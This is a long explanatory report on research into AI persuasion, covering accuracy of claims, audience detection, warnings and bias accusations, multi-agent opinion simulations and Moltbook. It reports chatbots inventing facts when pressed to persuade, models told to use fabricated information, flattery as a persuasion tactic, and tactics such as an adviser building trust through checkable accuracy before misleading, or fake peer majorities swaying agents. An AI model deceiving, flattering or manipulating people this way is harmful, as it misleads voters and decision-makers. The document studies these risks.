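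In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised an average of 15 pence more per person than canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### What listeners failed to notice

Hackenburg and colleagues also used an automated system to check the persuaders' claims against the web. The total number of claims a persuader made accounted for 89% of the variation in success, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If listeners had discounted false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

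After each conversation, participants rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were barely related to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims also contributed as much as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

Some of this insensitivity may come from how it was measured. The automated fact-checker made mistakes, which would weaken any correlation, and a listener can think a claim is wrong without thinking anybody lied. But measurement error doesn't easily explain why people felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

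Some of the AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Since listeners apparently couldn't tell the difference, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the systems. They suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections. But opinions formed with little thought tend to fade sooner, and the AI systems' effects lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

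These conversations had no second advocate to point out false claims, so the results describe what audiences notice unaided. A voter who hears from only one campaign's texting agent is in the same situation.

### When more persuasion meant less accuracy

In earlier experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues examined how persuasiveness and accuracy change together (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). They collected nearly 77,000 survey responses from British adults who had talked to AI systems about 707 political issues. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, assessed 466,769 claims and judged 81% accurate.

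Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Instructions and training made more difference. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. But this instruction made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under it, compared with 78% under other instructions.

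Training had mixed effects:

| Change to the model | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models sending whichever of at least 12 draft replies another model predicted would persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models imitating about 9,000 successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

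Accuracy fell where persuasion rose, but the false claims may not have been the cause. In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information. It made slightly more inaccurate claims than when told to use facts, as usual, and was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the paper, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that he suspects a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing them.

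On this account, making more claims persuades audiences more, but also exposes them to more false ones. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training produced 22.1 claims per conversation (29.7% inaccurate), compared with an average of 5.6 across all conditions (16% inaccurate). Someone talking to the most persuasive chatbot would therefore hear roughly three times as many accurate claims as average (15.5 instead of 4.7) and seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 instead of 0.9).

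Whether that person ends up better informed depends on which claims they remember and what the chatbot left out. Waldron quotes Rand's warning that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", which is how the tobacco companies' selective sharing worked. A fact-checker who checked only an advocate's statements would give a perfect score to one that shared only genuine, favourable noise readings.

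Competing campaigns have little reason to make their agents use fewer, better-checked claims. These results suggest that an agent making 20 claims will usually persuade more people than a rival making five carefully checked ones, at least when each talks to voters without the other present.

### Rival candidates with unequal accuracy

A companion paper in *Nature* tested chatbots that supported rival candidates in real elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before the American presidential election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. Each participant talked to a chatbot supporting one of the two leading candidates. The chatbots could move voters either way:

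| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Increase in people intending to vote for that candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each increase is relative to people who talked to the rival candidate's chatbot. Waldron reports that opposition voters' attitudes moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale in Canada and Poland, and by much less in the United States.

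Factual claims made the chatbot more persuasive here too. In Canada, the share of people intending to vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after an ordinary conversation with a chatbot arguing for him, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers had told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence.

The researchers had told the chatbots to be truthful, and their claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones. Waldron reports that politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the AI fact-checker's result. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), attribute the difference to "imbalances in what the models 'know'". Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, notes a similar pattern on social media, where users on the right share more inaccurate information.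 A model that learned from such material might repeat it, though the experiments did not test this explanation.

Voters don't seem to have consistently penalised the less accurate side. The right-leaning candidate's chatbot had the smaller effect in the United States and Poland but the larger one in Canada, and all of these differences could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the candidates and their supporters differed too. But it does show that one side's chatbot can be less accurate than the other's even when both use the same technology and get the same instruction to be truthful. An opponent could correct this imbalance by challenging false claims, but a voter who talks to each side's chatbot separately may hear more errors from one than from the other.

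### When the truth had an advantage

Persuasion about political candidates is a poor test of whether accurate claims have an advantage, because a vote has no correct answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead used questions with known answers, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Participants answered 30 two-option questions and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" whom the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, and answered again.

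The truth advantage varied a great deal between the four experiments. The following figures show how often the adviser won over people who had started with the other answer:

| Adviser and participants | Success arguing for the true answer | Success arguing for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with unsure participants | 76% | 82% |
| GPT-4.5 with confident participants | 81% | 48% |
| A one-line hint to confident participants, with no argument | 25% | 32% |
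| GPT-5 with confident participants | 78% | 63% |
| A human adviser with confident participants | 65% | 33% |

When participants were unsure, the AI persuaded them of false answers at least as easily as true ones. When they were confident, true answers usually did better in conversation but not with a bare hint, so something in the exchange of arguments must have helped people resist falsehoods. The advantage for true answers in the table narrowly missed statistical significance for GPT-5 but was clear for the human advisers.

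Jones and colleagues then combined the AI conversations from all four experiments, leaving out those in which the adviser's record might have affected the result. They estimated a truth advantage of about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

Nearly all of this advantage came from people who already had the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated chance of talking them out of it fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who started with the wrong answer, the AI's estimated chance of correcting them fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range. Conversation therefore protected knowledge people already had, but gave no such protection to people with little idea of the answer, who are the most likely to ask. Confidence wasn't a reliable sign of knowledge, since 45% of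 the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

An AI might also argue better for true answers only because its training has made them more familiar, in which case it would argue just as well for a false answer that was equally familiar. The results for human advisers are some evidence against this, since those arguing for a true answer did about as well when they had first got the question wrong (57%) as when they had got it right (55%).

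Human advisers did worst with false answers that they believed to be false, succeeding only 26% of the time in the last conversation. Language models have sometimes had similar difficulty. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 gave up their position in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a true one. GPT-4.5 made all of these concessions. GPT-5 made none in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had removed some of the hardest questions. If newer models follow instructions to defend a falsehood more reliably, audiences will lose one of the few signs that an answer is false.

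Jones and colleagues cite earlier debate experiments, by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, that found a stronger truth advantage. Judges in those experiments had an opponent's replies and quotations from a text to help them. Khan and colleagues found that better debaters had a weaker truth advantage when they argued alone. That fits the newer experiments, in which the truth advantage was smaller with AI advisers than with human ones.

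People seem much better at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones when an AI advocate faces an opponent. In Carro and colleagues' experiment on little-known science, lone AI advocates misled roughly as many people as they corrected, while debates corrected far more than they misled. The exception is Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19, where lone advocates were noticeably better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. Most adults had probably already heard a good deal about masks and vaccines, so this may be another case where existing knowledge helped people resist false claims.

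### Learning which advisers to distrust

Listeners who can't judge a claim might still learn to judge the source. To test this, Jones and colleagues gave students an AI adviser that argued for the right answer in each of four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. After every conversation, half the students learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against an answer the student had got right, with an average confidence of 95%.

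| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students had learned the correct answers | 67% gave up the right answer | 21% gave up the right answer |
| Students had not learned the correct answers | 38% gave up the right answer | 48% gave up the right answer |

Students who had seen the correct answers learned to distrust the adviser that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded people at least as well as one that had always been right. The ten-point difference in favour of the bad adviser could be chance. In an earlier experiment, when participants were unsure of their answers and received no feedback, the good and bad advisers both persuaded them about 90% of the time.

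In the early conversations without feedback, the students rejected false answers more often than true ones, but they apparently kept their own answer without concluding that the adviser was unreliable. Even people who did conclude this did not always act on it. In the first experiment, participants who had learned the correct answers rated the consistently wrong adviser 2.5 out of seven for reliability, but it still persuaded 61% of them in the last conversation.

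People learned from feedback which adviser to trust, but not which claims to believe. The 67% in the table are students who gave up a correct answer because an adviser with a good record told them to. An AI advocate could exploit this by being accurate about things an audience can check, such as bus timetables or the height of a building, and then misleading it about something it can't. In the experiment that compared AI and human advisers, a good record helped the AI much more than it helped the humans. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants after four correct answers and 55% after a mixed record, while human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%.

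Participants also could not tell why an adviser was wrong. Someone had instructed the always-wrong adviser to mislead them, but they thought it about equally likely that it was making mistakes. In a public dispute, people might forgive a campaign's agent for misleading them because they mistake the deception for an ordinary chatbot error.

Self-reported expertise in a subject did not protect participants from persuasion, but those who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, were slightly harder to persuade. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, though the experiments did not randomly assign it.

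Jones and colleagues' participants had no financial stake in answering correctly, and most were psychology students at one American university. The questions were not political, and people with strong loyalties would probably resist more, for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Public disputes also rarely provide feedback as quick and clear as the participants received. Residents may learn whether a data centre is as quiet as its developer promised only after it opens, and they will never receive a correct answer on whether it was worth having.

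### Warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them

If audiences can't be sceptical on their own, someone could warn them to be, but a warning can make people believe false claims less without helping them tell false claims from true ones. Suppose true claims move a person's belief by ten points and false ones by eight. If a warning cuts these shifts to nine and two, the person has become better at telling the claims apart. A cut to five and four would only make the person harder to persuade, so they would also learn less from good arguments.

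*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a test of a short warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can sound confident while being wrong, can be prompted "to persuade or manipulate", and may present information selectively. Participants then talked to an AI system that usually argued against their opinion on housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. The warning reduced the average change in opinion by about 48%. Telling participants which way the AI would argue, in addition to warning them, made no detectable difference.

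The warning barely changed people's overall trust in AI, which fell by less than one point out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance. But Orchinik and Rand did not check whether people discounted false claims more than true ones, so the study does not show that the warning helped people tell them apart. They suggest testing this next, and acknowledge that most of their topics have reasonable arguments on both sides.

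A warning that weakened all advocates equally would help only a little in an arms race. In the dilution model described earlier, where both advocates have a weight of 10 and the evidence has a weight of 1, opinion on a true claim settles at 0.52. A warning that halved both advocates' weights would raise this to 0.55. If the warning reached only the audience of the advocate who was wrong, opinion would rise to 0.69, but if it reached only the audience of the advocate who was right, opinion would fall to 0.38. A platform that warned people about only some campaigns' agents could therefore affect the outcome more than the arguments did.

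Revealing that a machine wrote a message seems to have little effect. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which AI-written policy messages moved opinions by almost ten points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw an AI label believed it, but they were persuaded about as much as people who saw no label or a label naming a human author. Orchinik and Rand's warning may have had a different effect because it gave people a reason to suspect the author's motives, which an AI label doesn't do. However, the label experiment also used written messages, while the warning came before a conversation.

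### Accusing a model of political bias

Rivals have an interest in making people suspicious of an AI advocate, whatever it says. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how accusing a model of political bias affects its ability to correct a misconception. They recruited 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as the claim that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers instructed to argue for the economists' view and remain truthful.

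Beforehand, some Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of left-leaning material, and some Democrats read that it contained a lot of right-leaning material. A stronger version of the message added true information linking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to the party they opposed, along with a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Because Altman had dealt with both parties, the researchers could suggest opposite biases in the same model without inventing anything.

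Among participants who saw no message, attachment to the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The milder accusation reduced this drop by 23% and the stronger one by 28%. The stronger accusation also lowered the share of people who gave up the misconception completely, from 34.4% to 22.1% among those who had held it strongly. The effects on Democrats and Republicans did not differ detectably.

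In this experiment the accusation made people less accurate, at least by the standard of economists' consensus, and it evidently did not help them tell good arguments from bad ones. They still listened, and after the stronger accusation they wrote more and argued back more, defending what they already believed against a source they now associated with their opponents. In another setting, this response might look like healthy deliberation.

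Unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, the stronger accusation slightly reduced people's general trust in chatbots. It also made them less willing to have AI challenge their opinions again and less supportive of politicians using it to research policy. This is some evidence that distrust spread beyond the conversation, although about three-quarters of the model's persuasive effect remained.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, people who read a neutral caution changed their minds about as much as those who read nothing. According to the preprint, the caution warned that any AI system may be biased despite its designers' efforts, and advised people to treat such systems as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". It resembled Orchinik and Rand's successful warning in many ways, but it did not say that anyone might be using the AI to manipulate the reader. People seem to react more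 to a suspected motive than to a reminder that the system makes mistakes.

Two campaigns whose agents run on the same supplier's model could each accuse it of favouring the other side. Both accusations might be plausible, as the photographs of Altman were. Each campaign's supporters would have a reason to dismiss the other's agent, even when it pointed out an invented court case or a wrong figure in a transport statement. Rivals can be expected to correct each other's errors in the public's mind only if people accept corrections from a source they have been told to distrust.

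## What happens when AI agents are also the audience

A voter who distrusts both campaigns' agents may ask another AI system which one is right. On X, users regularly call on the chatbot Grok during political arguments. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 41,735 such exchanges, in which Grok mostly supplied information but sometimes ruled on who was right or took a side. Some English planning officers already first see the public's arguments in PlanAI's summaries. As more people let agents read, filter and answer arguments for them, advocates gain more by writing for the agents.

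In one respect, agents are easier to target than people, because someone can test arguments on a copy of an agent first. A property developer that knows which model a council uses can try thousands of drafts on that model and submit whichever works best.

### How researchers simulate a population of agents

Most of the evidence on how agents respond to each other comes from simulations. Researchers run many copies of a language model as separate agents and give each one an opinion and some neighbours. They show each agent its neighbours' opinions, ask it to state its own again, and repeat this for several rounds. An agent's "opinion" is what the model outputs when asked, such as a yes or no, a probability or a short text. The language model determines how opinions change in these simulations, whereas classic models of opinion dynamics use a formula.

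In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) used a typical prompt. They reminded the model of a yes-or-no answer it had supposedly given, told it what percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite, and asked for a final answer. The model kept its answer until disagreement reached a threshold, then switched abruptly. Gemini 1.5 Flash usually switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched even when only a minority did.

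The threshold also depended on what the question asked about. When asked about its "feeling" towards something such as green energy, Gemini switched from yes to no half the time once 63% of peers disagreed, but switching from no to yes took 93%. When asked about its "values", switching from yes to no took 85% and switching from no to yes took 63%. Both models are now old, but an advocate writing for a newer one would have the same reason to look for the wording with the lowest threshold.

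### How a group gets stuck

In that test, the agents saw a count of opinions but no arguments. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied how such conformity affects a whole group. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, with 50 agents in each group. At each step, they showed one agent a list of everyone else's opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, even of their own previous choice.

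One formula fitted almost every model and pair of opinions:

probability of choosing A = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

Here m is A's lead in the group, from −1 (everyone supports B) to 1 (everyone supports A). β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures how much it leans towards A on its own. Tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 69% of the time, so the group moves towards A. But if 90% of the group already supports B, an agent chooses A only 8% of the time. The group then settles at about 94% for B and can stay there for a very long time, although every agent leans towards A. If h rises to 0.3, the leaning is strong enough to move the group to A.

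De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups could get stuck in this way on about 60% of the opinion pairs with a Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. They call this collective misalignment, by which they mean only that the group settled on the opposite of its usual choice. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the pairs included harmless preferences such as cats or dogs.

Agents that never change their opinion can push a group into this state, and the group may stay there after they leave. In one test, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the position of 50 others on whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect.

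How easily a rival can undo the change depends on which way the model leans. In the worked example, the researchers' theory implies that about 20 stubborn supporters of B would tip a group of 50 away from A, while two or three stubborn supporters of A could bring it back. With equal budgets, an advocate for A would therefore have a much easier task than an advocate for B.

Each agent responds to the majority it sees, so an attacker might be able to sway it with a fabricated list of peers instead of real agents. A false crowd that misled residents could also mislead an agent reading the discussion for them.

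### Drift, wording and stubborn agents

Conformity is only part of the explanation, because models also change their answers in ways their neighbours' opinions don't account for. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured this in eight small models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model received a starting probability that a claim was true and a peer's probability in one of four wordings, then gave a new answer. The 45 claims included common falsehoods, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory.

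If agents averaged opinions, as classic models of opinion change assume, each new answer would fall between the agent's old one and its peer's. Between 22% and 68% of the answers fell outside that range, depending on the language model. This is partly because of drift, a language model's tendency to revise its answer in a particular direction even when no peer has said anything. A drift of just 0.02 per round would move a group's average from 0.3 to 0.9 in 30 rounds, whatever the evidence.

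Dhayalkar turned the measurements into an update rule and used it to simulate 10,000 agents at a time. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the group's final average, but changing only the wording moved that average by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model. Groups based on four of the eight models ended up rating false claims as probably true. In groups of 12 live agents, changing the network moved the final answer on false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

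He also added stubborn agents that always rated the claim 95% likely to be true. When they made up 10% of the population, the share of runs ending in consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 100% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B. But the stubborn agents didn't win the others over, since the average opinion moved by at most 0.15.

Some of that fall may result from how consensus was measured. Dhayalkar counted a run as a consensus if the standard deviation of opinions was below 0.12. If 10% of agents stay at 0.95 and all the others agree on exactly 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.135. That run would not count as a consensus if the calculation included the stubborn agents.

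The two simulations' results for stubborn agents may differ because the other agents could see different information. In De Marzo and colleagues' groups, every agent saw the full list of opinions, so stubborn agents changed the apparent majority for everyone. In some cases, a group tipped when fewer than 10% of its agents were stubborn. Dhayalkar's agents met one neighbour at a time and rarely encountered a stubborn one. If this explanation is right, a forum that shows agents a running count of opinions gives a committed minority more power than one that shows them individual arguments.

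### Whether agents keep disagreeing

However, exchanging arguments doesn't necessarily preserve disagreement. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 agents discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration and elections for ten rounds. They gave each agent a role, such as nurse or factory worker, and assigned an even balance of opinions. The agents read only one another's reasoning. They also ran the same agents alone, with each rereading only what it had written in the previous round.

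Even alone, the agents lost an average of 44% of the variance in their opinions. Groups ended with less variance than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 runs. The groups rarely compromised. In 53 runs, every agent that still had a position was on the same side, and on average the groups ended further from neutral than they began. The researchers tried three ways of preserving disagreement, including telling agents that the number of arguments was not itself a reason, but these mostly delayed the loss by about one round.

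As with the panels of identical AI judges, a council shouldn't treat agreement among copies of one model as independent confirmation. If the agents started with opinions as similar as those on Habermolt, they would have even less disagreement to lose.

Fadel and colleagues used small models, and results vary more among larger ones. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) tested five more capable models in groups of six to ten. When groups of six exchanged written arguments, those using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost agreed, with final spreads of about 3 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Groups using models from DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba remained divided, with spreads of 59 to 76 points.

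DeepSeek's groups stayed divided while Claude's converged, which is not what one-to-one tests would have led researchers to expect. In those tests, DeepSeek's answer changed by 4.3 points for every ten-point change in a single neighbour's number, and Claude's changed by only 1.5. An advocate that tested its message on one agent could badly misjudge its effect on a group.

Yang found that AI agents did not polarise on their own. None of the five models moved away from a neighbour with a hostile opinion. In networks with two opposed communities, the gap between the communities shrank to 38% to 55% of its original size. When Yang instructed the agents to show confirmation bias, the gap stayed almost unchanged. Dhayalkar's smaller models did sometimes move away from a peer, in about 5% to 24% of the exchanges he analysed, so Yang's result may not apply to every model. The result also offers limited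 reassurance about public forums, because anybody who sets up an agent can instruct it to resist the other side.

Yang also proposes a way to tell whether a group's agreement came from discussion. Researchers start several groups with different average opinions and see where each ends up:

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × model's default answer

A κ near 0 means the agents averaged their opinions, while a κ near 1 means the model's default answer determined the outcome and the discussion made little difference. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude agents started at an average of about 48 out of 100 and ended near 2, while groups of Gemini agents stayed close to where they started.

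Under Yang's test, only Gemini's groups showed a genuine social process, and Claude's result was an artefact of the model. Claude's result is still better for reaching the truth, since a group that faithfully averages true and false beliefs keeps its errors. Yang also applied the test to a 2023 study by Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues, in which networks of agents tended to agree on the scientific consensus. He argues that the agents did average their beliefs on debatable questions but gave default answers on settled ones.

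### Two campaigns compete for an audience of agents

Default answers also complicate experiments with rival advocates. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Mehwish Nasim and Nicolas Fay had two campaign agents try to influence 30 others, one arguing for a claim and the other against it. Each could deliver up to 250 messages over 25 rounds, and eight quiet rounds followed. The 30 agents rewrote their opinions every round after reading those of the agents they followed and any campaign messages they received. Across 992 runs, the researchers tested eight claims, some false, some contested and some well supported.

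Even without campaigns, the population moved towards rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones. On the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, this drift accounted for about two-fifths of the change the researchers saw when both campaigns were active. They therefore compared every campaign with a matched run without one.

The audience agents still seemed to favor the truth. No campaign made them more accepting of a false claim, and even campaigns against well-supported claims made them more accepting of those claims. But the campaign agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, often refused to argue their side. An agent assigned to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism contradicted that claim in 97% of its messages, and one assigned to deny that vaccination had greatly reduced child deaths said in 58% of its messages that it had.

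These runs therefore provide little evidence about whether agents can resist a determined advocate for a falsehood. On the three contested claims, the campaign agents mostly argued as instructed. The two sides moved opinion on these claims in opposite directions when each campaigned alone, and largely offset each other when they competed.

The researchers also varied when two rival campaigns spent their budgets arguing over the claim that economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions. The campaign for the claim did best when its opponent was active at a different time. It gained 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1 by spending early against a late opponent, but only 0.03 when both spent late. The opponent generally did best by choosing the same period. Under every pair of schedules, at least one side could have done better by changing its own, so each would benefit from hiding its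 plans. This pattern held in 81% of statistical resamples, so it is likely but not certain. In a matched simulation that used numerical opinions instead of language, both sides would have spent late.

### Whose arguments models accept

A well-timed message may still fail if the model is less likely to accept arguments from its sender. Elbouanani and colleagues tested four open models from the Qwen and Llama families, using 5,376 political debates from Debate.org and nearly 150,000 simulated conversations. They recorded whether the model accepted each user's argument and, when two users took part, which one it preferred.

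When models read both sides of the original debates, they preferred left-wing participants in 61% of the comparisons that included them, right-wing participants in 33% and radical-right participants in 25%. Human voters chose winners much more evenly across the political spectrum. The models picked the same winner as the voters only 57% of the time.

Left-wing participants might simply have made better arguments or defended positions the models already favoured. To separate a user's politics from their position, the researchers had simulated users of every political orientation argue for both progressive and conservative positions. A left-wing user and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax rise, for example, one because it burdens workers and the other because it extends the power of the state. The gap remained:

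| Position the user defended | Model accepted a left-wing user's argument | Model accepted a radical-right user's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 80.1% | 45.9% |
| Conservative | 37.0% | 10.8% |

These figures come from the last turn of conversations with one user. The political ordering persisted when two users argued against each other.

Models may accept one side's arguments less often because those arguments are weaker, so unequal acceptance doesn't prove unfairness. Human reviewers checked that a sample of the arguments was of comparable quality, but a radical-right argument could still rest on a premise that a careful reader would reject. The strongest evidence that quality isn't the whole explanation comes from retraining. When Elbouanani and colleagues trained a Qwen model on political articles from Wikipedia, it was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept left-wing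 users' arguments than right-wing users'. After training on matching articles from the AI-generated encyclopedia Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points more likely to accept right-wing users' arguments. In a larger Qwen model, the gap in favor of left-wing users was 8.6 points with the Wikipedia articles and almost zero with the Grokipedia ones. The users' profiles and the conversation procedure were the same, so the training had changed which arguments the models accepted.

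An agent that accepts some reasons more readily than others can treat people unfairly even when they all want the same outcome. Two residents might oppose a data centre, one because the noise would burden low-paid hospital staff and the other because the council is overriding local property owners. If the council's agent accepts the first reason more readily, it may give the second less weight in its summary, and the planning conditions may address only the first.

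Advocates could adapt by presenting every objection in terms the model tends to accept. Their principals might win more often, but the council would learn less about what those principals actually thought. Elbouanani and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, so those models may not have a gap of the same size or direction.

### What agents do on Moltbook

In simulations, researchers ask agents to reconsider their opinions in every round. Nobody has to do this on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, and agents there seldom engage with one another's arguments. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. Of the agents that posted, 91.4% never commented in their own threads. An automated classifier found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts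 they answered, and found disagreement in only 0.01% of comments.

The platform's instructions explain much of this behaviour. Agents regularly fetch a checklist from Moltbook and carry out its steps. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that limits on posting changed behaviour immediately, while general advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners also shape behaviour by writing files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so the agent works more like a programmable persona than an independent participant.

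Other researchers disagree about whether the agents influence each other. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and drifted away from their stated personas. Early hostile posts led to more conflict in later replies, but agents usually disengaged instead of escalating. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that feedback and direct interaction did little to change what agents wrote, and that no agents gained lasting influence.

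Garcia and his co-authors found that activity on Moltbook follows many of the same statistical patterns as activity in human communities, including how attention to posts fades over time. But a forum can have these patterns without its members considering each other's reasons.

It is also unclear how much of the activity was the agents' own. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, assessed this from the timing of posts. Agents wake at regular intervals to check the site, so steady posting suggests an agent following its schedule, while irregular posting suggests a person intervening. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral stories, including agents' claims to be conscious and their invention of a religion, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent. Security researchers had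 already found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents.

Irregular timing is ambiguous evidence, though. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents they examined, but attributed it to automation because many posted less than a minute apart. Both explanations can be true, since a person can start a script that posts hundreds of times on its own. Li's best supporting evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours afterward, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests their owners were paying attention, but it doesn't show who wrote the posts.

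An apparent public debate between thousands of agents may reflect the decisions of a few owners. Li found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments before the platform intervened.

### Agents as participants and as stand-ins for people

The simulations are most useful as evidence about agents themselves. A council that uses a model to read objections needs to know how that model responds to repetition, wording and apparent majorities, whether or not people respond the same way. But the results may not carry over to other systems. Many of the tested models are small or old, and most of the simulated groups contained copies of a single model. A real forum would probably mix models, and its agents might have web search and detailed instructions. The results also differed so much between models that a council would need to test its own model with its own prompts.

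Using these agents to predict how people would deliberate is much harder to justify. When Nasim and Fay let their agents choose their own starting opinions in a pilot, every agent hedged and none of them disagreed. The researchers had to assign the starting opinions before they could study how opinions changed. A model may also already know the accepted answer to a factual question, as Claude did when asked whether the Earth is flat, while a group of people might have to discover it.

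Nasim and Fay cite a comparison with human discussions on more than 100 topics, which found that groups of role-playing models converged more than people did. They describe their own results as evidence about artificial populations. Fadel and colleagues and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also make no claims about people. A council that used role-playing models to predict how residents would respond to a proposed noise limit would probably overestimate how much they would agree with one another.

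## Norms for how an AI advocate should argue

A council can test the model that reads its residents' submissions, but it has no control over the agents that write them. Their principals, the vendors that adapt them and the suppliers that train the models determine how those agents behave. Six norms would each address a failure that researchers have already seen. An AI advocate would say that it is an AI and whom it speaks for, assert nothing it has reason to think false, and reveal serious evidence against its side. It would also argue at a length and pace that let the audience check its claims, answer its opponent's best argument, and stay within what its principal believes.

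### Whether AI persuasion differs from ordinary rhetoric

People have distrusted skilled persuaders at least since Plato attacked the sophists, who taught rhetoric for money in ancient Athens. If AI advocates are only a new kind of sophist, they may not need their own norms. In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna looks for a difference between AI persuaders and sophists in the most favourable case, where AI systems give people genuine evidence and arguments. He uses Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas's definition of rational persuasion, in which one person intentionally gives another only reasons, and the other changes their mind because they recognise some of those reasons. Since an AI system may have no intentions, McKenna treats whoever deploys it as the persuader.

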